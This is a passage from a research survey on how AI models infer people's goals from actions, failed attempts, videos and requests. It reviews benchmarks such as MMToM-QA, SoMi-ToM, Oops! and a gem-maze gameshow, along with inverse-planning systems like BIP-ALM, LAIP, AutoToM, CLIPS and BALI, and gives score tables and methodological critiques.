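| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o, retested in 2026 | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 |
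| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

The earlier models often confused deliberate hindering with help that failed because the helper had a false belief. They did fairly well when a question assumed that a character was helping, but badly when it assumed hindering. They also misread the videos, for example when an object was too small to see or a hand covered it, so some of their errors may have come from failing to identify what a character picked up.

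GPT-5.4 does much better on social goals here than on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, possibly because the characters here talk. Kevin's goal is clear from the conversation, and the model mainly has to compare what Jessica said with what she knew. In MMToM-QA, Mary says nothing, so the model has to infer her goal from an object she didn't take.

### Preparatory steps in Minecraft

*SOMI-TOM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses crafting tasks in the video game Minecraft. Three characters controlled by GPT-4o work together to make boats, chests, doors or pickaxes. To make a boat, for example, they have to collect logs, turn them into planks, build a crafting table and then use more planks for the boat. Each of the 35 tasks comes with one question about the group's final goal. Another 140 questions are about who did what, and 1,050 are about what materials or tools a character has.

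The models could see the characters' conversations and the game's messages as subtitles. On the goal questions, these were the scores of five models, where guessing would give 33%:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| VideoLLaMA 3 7B | 54.3% | 57.1% |

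People also scored 100%, although that score seems to be based on only 21 answers to seven questions. With 35 goal questions in total, the difference between 94.3% and 100% is two questions.

One typical error was to mistake a preparatory step for the final goal. A model watched characters collect logs and concluded that they wanted logs for their own sake, although they were collecting them to make a boat, which appeared at the end of the video. Another model made the opposite error by deciding that characters who were making doors wanted to build a house. Both models chose the wrong level in a hierarchy of goals.

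The high scores are less impressive than they look because the group always succeeds, so a model can often answer correctly by picking the last item crafted. Sometimes it may not need the video at all. In one example question, the options are "craft 2 boats", "collect logs" and "craft a crafting table", and anyone who knows the recipes can tell that the second and third are steps towards the first.

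In the questions about materials, characters often announce that they will collect three logs and then find only two, and the models tended to count three. They made this mistake despite a warning in the prompt that a command to collect something might fail. The best model, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, got 59.5% of these questions right, compared with 90.0% for people. The models recognised the intention but not the failure, which is the opposite of the usual difficulty with failed attempts.

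### Real failures and mere detours

Most of the behaviour in these tests is a detour on the way to success:

| Test | What goes wrong | Real failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | The character doesn't know where things are | No, the demonstration ends with the task done |
| MMToM-QA | The character looks in the wrong places | No, the clip stops during a search that can still succeed |
| MuMA-ToM | A character gives or follows bad advice | Yes, some searches and some attempts to help fail |
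| SoMi-ToM | Single steps fail, and one character may obstruct the others | Only of single steps, since the group always makes the item |

SoMi-ToM comes closest to showing bad planning. In one task, Jack tries to make planks before he has any logs. A message in the game shows what is missing, and he goes back to collect logs. A mistake like this wastes a few seconds, whereas the agent in the gem maze can never get its key back.

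In 15 of the 35 Minecraft tasks, a character called Jane secretly tries to delay the others, for example by taking away their crafting table. The goal question is about "the people in the video" as a group, so the correct answer is still the item they make, even though that answer is wrong for Jane. A question about her own goal would be a harder test, because she pretends to cooperate and the others make the item anyway.

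MuMA-ToM includes failed searches, but its questions don't require a model to infer a goal from a failed search alone. In one example, Kevin never finds the magazine in the cabinet, but the question is about Jessica. A question about what Kevin wanted would be too easy because his goal is already clear from the conversation.

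## Verbal descriptions and videos of failed attempts

A story can give away a character's goal even if nobody in it speaks, because the narrator has already interpreted what happened. Compare two descriptions of a failed act from Meltzoff's experiments:

- The man tried to press the button with a stick, but he missed.
- The man brought a stick down on the box, just to the left of the button. He did this three times.

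The first description states the goal after the words "tried to", so a reader only has to find it there. To infer the goal from the second, the reader has to work out why someone would hit a box next to its button.

### How wording affects a text test

"Missed" also reveals the goal, because people can only miss something they were aiming for. A tester can delete words like these, but the writer's choice of facts is harder to correct for. The second description mentions the button and leaves out the table, the lid and the man's other hand. Suppose a writer who knows the goal would mention the button 95% of the time if it was the target and 30% of the time if it wasn't. The mention alone then roughly triples the odds that the button was the target, before the reader considers what the man did. The text questions about household searches avoid this problem because a program lists everything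 in the scene.

A verb form can also name an intended result without indicating whether it was achieved, as in "The carpenter was building a gazebo." *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026) tested whether seven small, openly available language models understand this. Ma and Miyao gave the models 100 such sentences and asked, for example, whether the carpenter built a gazebo. The correct answer is "unknown", but six of the models answered "true" at least 94% of the time, and the seventh did so 53% of the time. When the sentences also described an event that prevented completion, such as a storm destroying the frame before the roof was on, the models still answered "true" in 46% to 75% of cases.

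These models were given the goal and assumed that the person had reached it. An assistant that made this mistake would fail to notice that someone needed help. Explaining the grammatical rule in the prompt reduced one model's error rate from 53% to 9%, but it then began to reject valid inferences, such as from "were running" to "ran". All seven models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest systems.

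Wording may affect human readers too. *Understanding How Grammatical Aspect Influences Legal Judgment* cites evidence that verb forms can bias how people picture a crime, and possibly how intentional they think it was. A tester who compares a model with people should therefore give both identical text.

Two large collections of written theory-of-mind questions include failed actions. In one of them, *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) list "completion of failed actions" among 31 abilities. None of the eight standard psychological tasks they adapted covers this ability, so they wrote at least 20 extra questions for it. The English stories average about 67 words, which leaves little room for irrelevant facts.

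In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) include a multiple-choice version of Meltzoff's experiment among their 46 tasks. They wrote a few examples of each task, had GPT-5.1 generate many more, and asked trained annotators to answer them independently. A reviewer then revised or discarded questions on which people and GPT-5.1 disagreed. This probably removed many bad questions, but it may also have removed stories in which the goal was unclear, and could favour GPT-5.1, which was one of the 22 models tested. The best models scored above 80% overall, but failed acts are too small a part of the collection for that figure to show how well models understand them.

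### A gameshow described in words

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) turned the gem maze into text in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*. A contestant called Alice wants a gold, silver or bronze trophy on an obstacle course with locked doors. In one scenario, the gold trophy is behind two doors, the silver behind one and the bronze behind none, and Alice picks up a key. The reader rates from 1 to 7 how likely it is that she wants each trophy.

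There are 18 scenarios in four versions. Keys open any door in one version, only doors of their own colour in another, and only doors of a different colour in a third. The fourth has no doors and describes distances and steps. The researchers recruited 46 people, and 14 to 16 of them rated each scenario. They excluded six people who disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of their seven scenarios, which probably makes the human answers look more uniform than they were.

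NIPE divides the work between a language model and an inverse planner:

1. GPT-3.5 translates the sentences into code, after seeing two or three examples. The code specifies the layout, the rules in PDDL, and what Alice did.
2. The program draws a concrete map that fits the description.
3. A planner calculates the cost of reaching each trophy, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior.

The planner assumes a near-optimal Boltzmann agent. It also assumes that contestants prefer trophies that are easier to reach, with prior probability P(g) ∝ 1 / C(g), where C(g) is the minimum cost of a plan to reach trophy g.

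NIPE's correlation with the average human ratings was 0.93. GPT-4, which received the same instructions as the human participants, reached 0.66. GPT-3.5 reached only 0.10 on its own, though it was good enough to do the translation for NIPE.

The largest differences came from unusual rules. Suppose the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, the bronze is behind a red door, and keys only open doors of a different colour. If Alice picks up a red key, she must want gold or silver. In scenarios with this rule, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated negatively with people's, probably because it matched the colours of keys and doors. GPT-4's correlation was close to zero because it applied the rule in only some of them.

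In another scenario, the language models fail to keep track of distance. The gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver 3 steps south and the bronze 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. People and NIPE chose bronze, while both language models chose silver. Ying and colleagues suggest that the models chose silver because it was closer to Alice, but it was closer only at the start. After four steps, she has walked past the silver trophy and is one step away from both silver and bronze.

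The inverse planning calculation shows how much that last step matters. Suppose that the Boltzmann noise setting is 1, Alice can step in four directions, and picking up a trophy counts as one more step:

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| After 3 steps south | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After 4 steps south | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The model still assigns some probability to the silver trophy because Alice might have taken a random false step. It cannot represent someone who wanted that trophy but walked past it without noticing it.

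These scenarios show only the first part of Alice's behaviour, and she hasn't failed at anything. NIPE would probably misinterpret a wasted key for the same reason as other models that assume Boltzmann agents. Ying and colleagues leave agents with limited planning ability to future work. The comparison also favoured NIPE, because the researchers gave it worked examples of the translation but gave the language models no examples and didn't ask them to reason step by step.

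### The same animation under different rules

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a later system that combines text with animations. A small vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the rules and writes a PDDL domain and a description of the agent, including its possible goals and what it can see. The model then converts each video frame into symbols by examining one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS, the inverse planner from the original gem maze study, infers what the agent wants.

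The researchers tested LIRAS on 110 gem-maze animations with five sets of rules and recruited 20 people for each set. They also used two older experiments. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a favourite food truck. In the other, an astronaut crosses different types of terrain and may pick up packages on the way, and the observer infers how much the astronaut values each package.

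These are correlations with average human judgements. In "Same model, no planner", Gemini answered the question after seeing the symbolic description that LIRAS produced. The last column gives the correlation between two halves of the human group, which is a rough guide to how high a correlation to expect.

| Task | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Same model, no planner | People with people |
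|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gem maze | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Keys open other colours | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Food trucks, preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 | – |
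| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | – |

o3, a model trained to reason before answering, did about as well as LIRAS in four of the five versions of the maze. Its results are much better than GPT-4's in the gameshow, although the tasks differ. LIRAS's clearest advantage over o3 was in the two older experiments. Gemini did poorly even with the symbolic description, so its problem was not only in reading the images. It also had trouble working out what the actions implied.

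The researchers used some animations under more than one set of rules, so they could measure the effect of a single sentence. In one animation, the agent walks up a few squares and turns right towards a blue key. If each key works only once, people think gem B is the most likely goal, because an agent that wanted another gem would have gone to a nearer key. If keys are reusable, the same key can open both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally. LIRAS's ratings shifted in the same way. o3's shifted in roughly the opposite way, rating the two gems about equally when keys worked once and favouring B when they were reusable.

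Ying and colleagues wanted to include AutoToM, which accepts only text, so they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to describe each animation. Both models often left things out or got them wrong, so the researchers had to abandon the comparison. If a tester uses a model to turn videos into text, a wrong answer about the goal may therefore come from an error in the description.

### Real accidents on video

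Videos can show failures without anyone having to describe them, and the internet has plenty of real examples. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. The clips average about 9 seconds and include clumsy movements, bad plans, social blunders and bad luck, such as someone jumping off a raft and tripping into the sea.

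Online workers marked the moment when each failure began. Three people labelled each test video, and the researchers removed clips in which most workers saw no failure or the failure came right at the beginning or end. The typical spread between the labels was about half a second. When a fourth person labelled the test videos, 88% of the new labels were within one second of an earlier label, and 62% were within a quarter of a second.

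People therefore agree well on when things go wrong, but they may still disagree about the goal. Two viewers could mark the same frame of a skateboarding accident while one thinks the skater wanted to jump over the steps and the other thinks they wanted to slide down the rail.

### Learning goals from accidents

*Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) collected descriptions of goals by asking workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" for 4,675 training videos and 3,404 test videos. A program reduced each answer to a subject, verb and object, such as "athlete wins game". The researchers had to correct its output for phrases like "tries to", because it kept extracting "try" as the verb. The workers used these phrases naturally, and the same phrases give away the answer in a text test.

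The video model never saw these descriptions during its main training. It divides a video into one-second clips, summarises the movement in each, and then uses a transformer to adjust each summary in light of the others. It learned from two tasks. One was to say whether a clip came before, during or after the start of the failure. The other was to detect when the researchers had swapped two parts of a video or inserted a piece of another one. Training minimised the combined error:

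L = L(failure) + 0.5 × L(order)

The idea was that a model has to represent what people are trying to do in order to tell when it goes wrong. To test this, Epstein and Vondrick froze the model and trained a simple linear layer to predict the workers' words from its summaries. They did the same with a network trained to recognise actions in Kinetics, a large collection of mostly successful actions, and with random features:

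| Source of the summaries | Subject | Verb | Object | All three | All three, within top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on accidents | 34.3% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Trained on Kinetics | 26.8% | 27.3% | 36.0% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| Random features | 23.7% | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.4% | 8.7% |

The model trained on accidents usually did best, but only by a small margin. Random features were almost as good at predicting the object, so much of that score probably comes from predicting common answers. Exact-match scoring also penalises reasonable alternatives: if the workers wrote that a man wanted to open a bottle, "remove cork" would count as wrong.

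These scores are also only partly about goals, because they combine results from two parts of the video. For the part before the failure, the correct answer was the goal, and for the part after it, the correct answer was what went wrong. Since the person hasn't yet made a mistake in the first part, the goal predictions test recognition of an unfinished action, not inference from a failed one.

A further experiment comes closer to inferring the goal from the failure itself. Epstein and Vondrick slightly changed the summaries of clips that showed the failure so that the model would classify them as intentional, while keeping the sequence coherent. They then used the linear layer to get descriptions again. The goal the workers had described appeared among the top five answers 1.6 percentage points more often, and their description of the failure 3.3 points less often. The corresponding changes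 for the Kinetics network were 0.4 and 0.3 points.

The changes were in the right direction, but 1.6 points is not much. The model may also have moved the summaries towards a typical scene before an accident, without identifying what this particular person wanted.

### A smaller set with clearer goals

In *Tragedy Plus Time*, Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang (2022) turned the descriptions into a classification test called W-Oops. They merged similar goals, so that jumping over a fence and jumping over a chair both became "jump over obstacle", and removed categories with fewer than 15 videos. They also checked every video by hand and could discard any whose goal was ambiguous. This left about 2,100 videos, with 44 types of goal and 30 types of accident.

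Their best model's mean average precision for goals, which measures how well it ranked the correct categories, was 52.6. A perfect score is 100, and chance was 2.7. The model saw the whole video, including the failure. It was trained on the goal labels, whereas Epstein and Vondrick's video model was not, so the scores can't be compared directly.

The result shows that a model can often recognise the general type of goal in these videos. However, removing ambiguous cases made the test easier, and a bicycle in the first frame already suggests that someone wants to ride it. Chakravarthy and colleagues also found that the type of goal partly predicts the type of accident, so a model might recognise a familiar accident and name the goal that usually precedes it. Comparing the model with a baseline given only one frame from before the accident would show how much the person's movements contribute.

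### Newer models and the missing question

More recent tests of vision-language models on accident videos use different questions. *Black Swan* (2024) contains 15,469 questions and tasks based on 1,655 of the Oops! videos. A model has to predict what happens next, work out what happened in a hidden middle section, or describe the whole event. In one video, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and ornaments fly towards a woman. The questions cover who fell over and whether the tree came down, but not what the man was trying to do, so a model could answer them all correctly without inferring his goal.

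*Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (2024) also uses Oops! videos, and has models explain why an action went wrong. A model could answer "He slipped on the ice" without knowing whether the man was running for a bus or chasing a dog. High scores on these tests would show that a model understands accidents, and low scores could come from missing a small movement, so the scores would be weak evidence of how well a model infers goals.

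Other recent tests do cover goal inference, but they use ordinary behaviour. *EgoIntent* (2026) contains 3,014 short steps from 32 first-person videos. Each clip ends before the outcome of the step is visible, so a model cannot simply name the result. The model must infer what the person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. But the paper's experiments show that a model can score highly without making real use of the order of events, and the people in the videos mostly act competently.

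### What the labels are worth

Accident videos show real failures and open-ended goals, but their goal labels are the workers' guesses, usually made after seeing the accident. Some clips are pranks, in which the person who falls and the prankster have opposite goals.

Wrong labels make scores less meaningful. If the workers were right about the goal in 90% of videos, a system that always identified the true goal would score only about 90%. A system that made the same mistakes as the workers would score 100% and rank higher, despite being less accurate.

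*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test built from 3,477 wearable-device recordings of 348 people whose true goals are known. People chose the correct goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best vision-language model did so 84% of the time. When models had to come up with the goal themselves, they gave a relevant answer only 55% of the time. The human error rate of about 7% gives a rough idea of how often people guess wrong, but they might do worse on a brief clip of an accident with no list of options.

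Researchers could improve the labels by asking several people for the goal, showing some of them only the part of the video before the accident, and keeping all the answers. If people who see the accident name different goals from those who don't, the labels partly reflect hindsight. If people disagree even without seeing the accident, a model that gives several goals similar probabilities may be more accurate than one that confidently predicts the most common answer.

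## Language models combined with inverse planning

In the gameshow test, NIPE used a language model only to translate the story, and a planner did the inference. This works when someone can state the rules of the world in a few lines, but nobody can do that for a whole kitchen, so other systems use the language model for more than translation.

### Jobs for the language model

A language model can propose candidate goals, so the researcher doesn't need a fixed list. But Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the goals the model proposes. If the true goal is missing, all the probability goes to wrong goals. Overlapping goals are also a problem. In one study below, a language model listed a love of Indian food and a love of spicy food as separate hypotheses about the same woman, although both could be true.

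A language model can also translate the scene for the planner. Translation errors are hard to correct later because the planner usually treats every translated fact as certain. For example, if the translation left out the chips in Mary's cabinet, closing the cabinet would no longer count as evidence against the chips being her goal.

The language model can also replace the planner by estimating how likely each action is under each goal. These estimates may contain the same misunderstanding as a direct answer, and multiplying them across steps compounds any consistent bias. If the model overrates one goal by a factor of 1.2 at every step, the error reaches a factor of about 38 after 20 steps.

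Finally, the language model can build the agent model by choosing which mental states to include. If it leaves out beliefs, someone who opens an empty cabinet will seem uninterested in the object they hoped to find there.

Most of the systems below use existing language models with little or no extra training. *MindZero* (2026) instead trains a model to infer goals online in gridworld and household settings.

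### BIP-ALM and the household searches

Jin and colleagues built BIP-ALM to answer the household questions in their own benchmark, MMToM-QA. GPT-4 turns the text into a list of facts and actions, and a vision program does the same for the video. The system then tracks where the character might still expect to find each object. A much smaller language model, GPT-J or LLaMA 2, takes the goal, the state of the apartment and these possible locations as input. The system records the probability this model assigns to the character's actual next action.

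To compare two answers, each with a goal g and a current belief b, BIP-ALM calculates a likelihood ratio:

P(g₁, b₁ | s, a) / P(g₂, b₂ | s, a) = [π(aₜ | g₁, b₁) × P(b₁ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] / [π(aₜ | g₂, b₂) × P(b₂ | b̂ₜ₋₁, sₜ)] × Π π(aᵢ | g₁, b̂ᵢ) / Π π(aᵢ | g₂, b̂ᵢ)

Here π is the language model's probability for an action, and b̂ is the system's estimate of what the character believed earlier. The first fraction compares how well the two answers explain the latest action and how plausible their beliefs are. The second does the same for all the earlier actions. If the ratio is above 1, BIP-ALM chooses the first answer.

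In one example, Karen opens an oven containing a plate and a cupcake, then closes it. The question is whether she wants a salmon or the plate. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 at first favours the plate because there is one in the oven, although Karen may not have known that. After she closes the oven, the ratio is 1.32 in favour of the salmon. This is the correct answer, but the ratio corresponds to a probability of only 0.57. It still scores as fully correct because, with two options, any probability above 0.5 does.

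On the text-only goal questions, BIP-ALM with GPT-J scored 61.7% and GPT-4 scored 34.0%. Other results from the same paper help to explain the gap:

| System | True belief (2.1) | False belief (2.2) | Updated belief (2.3) | Future actions (2.4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 73.3 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | 52.0 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 56.0 | 52.3 |
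| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, before training | 44.0 | 58.7 | 26.7 | 56.0 | 46.3 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, after training | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 |

SymbolicToM, as used here, keeps only the sentences that mention the objects in the question. It raised GPT-4's score by 14 points without any Bayesian inference, so cleaner input alone might account for half of the gap. Before training, BIP-ALM did no better than guessing, and it beat GPT-4 only because GPT-4 scored far below chance.

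Training on 20,000 examples added 15 points. The examples came from 1,000 searches by the same planner that produced the test searches, so GPT-J had learned how this particular character behaves. Even then, it correctly answered only 31% of Type 2.3 questions, in which the character closes a container without taking anything. The inference procedure can't correct a wrong action probability.

Jin and colleagues also tested BIP-ALM on the 60 goal questions from searches by real people in new apartments. With text alone, BIP-ALM scored 53.3% with GPT-J and 60.0% with LLaMA 2, too close to chance to show much. Adding video raised the scores to 75.0% and 68.3%, compared with 45.0% for GPT-4V. However, BIP-ALM's vision program received the true outlines of the objects and the person's true pose, while GPT-4V received only eight frames and the text.

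### Which steps the language model can do itself

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested how much of the calculation a language model can handle. In their system, LAIP, the language model proposes hypotheses about what an agent prefers. For each hypothesis separately, it then estimates how likely the agent would be to make each possible move. After the agent moves, an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule.

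In the first study, an agent sees that a Chinese restaurant is open but walks past it, towards a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. When the Japanese restaurant comes into view, the agent turns around and goes back to eat Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the obvious explanation is that the agent likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. If the Japanese restaurant is open, the walk is hard to explain by any firm preference.

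GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses, which every system used. When the restaurant was closed, LAIP gave the obvious explanation a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o answered directly. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, raised the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, the kind served where it ended up. When the restaurant was open, LAIP lowered the probability of the same explanation to 0.3% and put 41.8% on three hypotheses about weak or random preferences.

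The second study used ten walks and seven language models. The researchers compared each system's probabilities with an exact Bayesian solution. This solution assumes that an unseen restaurant is open with probability 0.95 and that the agent takes the shortest route to its favourite, apart from a 1% chance of a random move. These are the correlations with the exact solution:

| Language model | Separate estimates, program applies Bayes' rule | Separate estimates, language model applies Bayes' rule | All steps in one prompt | Told to think step by step | Direct answer |
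|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |

The first two columns differ only in whether the model or a program does the arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 needed a program because they lost the information in their estimates when they did the calculations themselves. GPT-4o didn't need one, and improved because the researchers made it estimate the probabilities separately for each hypothesis. This takes many more calls to the model than a direct answer, so the two methods used very different amounts of computation, although they had the same information.

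The exact solution is also only as good as its assumptions, and the researchers collected no human judgements of these walks.

LAIP also did well on the household goal questions, scoring 67.5% with GPT-4, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. On Type 2.3 it scored 80.4%, more than the 65.0% for people reading the same text. GPT-4 can apparently predict that someone who wants chips wouldn't leave them in the cabinet, but it doesn't use this prediction when asked what the person wants. LAIP still scored only 46.6% on Type 2.2, where the question attributes a false belief to the character.

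In a final study, Gelpí and colleagues dropped the fixed list of actions. Carol watches her colleague Alice choose lunch four times and has to guess Alice's favourite food. Alice eats what she likes only once because of circumstances such as illness or being in a small town that has only fast food. LAIP gave Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences, a combined probability of 0.37, compared with 0.05 when the language model answered directly. The direct answer favoured plain, cheap or home-cooked food.

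LAIP handled this well because almost anyone in that town would eat fast food, so eating it is weak evidence of a preference. But this result comes from a single story. LAIP also had to match Alice's choices to its predictions by similarity of wording, which is a crude substitute for a probability.

### AutoToM and ThoughtTracing

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model build the agent model as well. AutoToM starts with the latest action and as few mental states as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds a goal, a belief or an observation, or looks one step further back. It judges each version by

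U = −H − 0.02 × n

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and n is the number of hidden mental states. AutoToM stops when U reaches −0.693. With two options and three hidden states, it stops once one option has a probability of about 0.67.

With GPT-4o, AutoToM scored 62.3% on the household goal questions, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4o alone. Zhang and colleagues gave both systems the same text, which combined the video and the written description, so better access to the scene doesn't explain the 30-point gain. But AutoToM used far more computing, making about 31 calls to GPT-4o per question.

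Little of the gain seems to come from updating over time. AutoToM scored 75.5% on the goal and belief questions together. A version that used only the last action scored 74.3%, and one that used every action scored 76.5% but made nine times as many calls as the last-action version. Most of these questions evidently depend on a single informative action, so they are a weak test of whether a system can combine evidence.

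ThoughtTracing, described in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to SIPS. It keeps four hypotheses about a character's thoughts, written in ordinary language. After each action, the language model extends each hypothesis and rates how likely the action was under it on a six-point scale. The program resamples the hypotheses when a few of them dominate. The language model then summarises them and uses the summary and the story to answer the question.

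Kim and colleagues tested it on 200 household questions with the names of rooms and objects replaced by letters, so that a model couldn't rely on where people usually keep things. ThoughtTracing generally improved the overall scores, but on the goal questions it often did harm:

| Language model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ThoughtTracing | ThoughtTracing, then step-by-step reasoning |
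|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 56.1% | 37.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 44.9% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6% | 28.6% | 21.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.6% | 40.8% |

There were only about 100 goal questions, so some of these differences may be chance. But ThoughtTracing on its own lowered the score of all four models. Kim and colleagues found that when a character repeatedly came across an object and left it there, the models often guessed that the character wanted it, which likely explains the lower scores. GPT-4 made the same mistake with the cabinet, but here the models repeated it at every step.

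The system was also tested with parts removed. Giving all hypotheses equal weight lowered the overall household score by 2 to 9 points, depending on the language model. Leaving out the description of what the character had noticed lowered it by 0 to 7 points. Both parts seem to help a little, but the paper doesn't give separate results for the goal questions.

### CLIPS: following an ambiguous request

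An assistant can infer a person's goal from what they say as well as what they do. CLIPS, introduced in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the person has a plan for both partners and mentions part of it. In a two-player gem maze, for example, someone walks towards a door and asks for a red key when there are several. The assistant has to work out which gem the person wants and which key would help.

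CLIPS keeps a real planner for the actions and uses the language model only for the request:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

Here π is a joint plan for goal g, uₜ is what the person says and aₜ is what the person does. To estimate the probability of a request, CLIPS lists short commands that would fit the plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone would be to express each command in the words of the request. CLIPS deliberately leaves out the assistant's own actions, because otherwise an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

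The researchers wrote 30 maze problems with four possible gems, and 100 people each judged 15 of them. In this table, precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that it chose:

| | Probability of true goal | Precision of help | Recall of help | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
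| Inverse planning from the request alone | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Inverse planning from actions alone | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from requests alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Guessing would also give 0.25, so actions alone were almost useless here. This reflects the choice of problems more than the quality of inverse planning, because the researchers designed some of them so that the actions would leave the goal open. An assistant that relied on actions alone also needed plans 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS.

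The comparison with GPT-4V is less fair. CLIPS had an exact description of the maze and every action, while GPT-4V saw only the last frame of the animation, along with the rules and the request, and had one attempt per problem. GPT-4V's poor result may come from misreading the picture as much as from failing to infer the goal.

Comparing inverse planning with a "literal" assistant is a better test of what the planner adds. The literal assistant used a language model to interpret the request without considering any goal, and its precision was at most 0.65 and its recall at most 0.54. Inverse planning from the same request reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.83, so considering why the person made the request helped a lot.

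The person in these problems seems to act sensibly throughout, but some requests are incomplete. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when the gem requires two. CLIPS fetches both, but the literal assistants don't.

### BALI: when to ask a question

BALI, the cooking assistant that Ghose and colleagues built, also combines words and actions. The person names a preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and starts cooking. A language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits the likely dishes. BALI is only loosely a form of inverse planning because it doesn't calculate how probable the person's actions would be under each dish. It uses Bayes' rule mainly to predict how the answer to a question would change its estimates.

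The robot asks a question when

H > C × log(n)

H is the robot's uncertainty about the dish, n is the number of possible dishes, and C is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. If all dishes are equally likely, H equals log(n), so the robot asks as soon as C drops below 1.

The researchers ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, averaging about 23 steps each, in which the robot had no list of recipes. "Small" means the language model was Phi-4-mini, and "large" means it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. GOOD is an earlier system that infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone.

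| System | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three | Robot mistakes per session | First correct guess | Last incorrect guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, small | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 | 41% | 60% |
| Language model alone, large | 45.4% | 74.9% | 11.4 | 35% | 70% |
| Actions alone | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 | 23% | 77% |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 | 24% | 60% |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 | 20% | 60% |
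| BALI with questions, small | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 | Within 10% | 6–7% |
| BALI with questions, large | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 | Within 10% | 6–7% |

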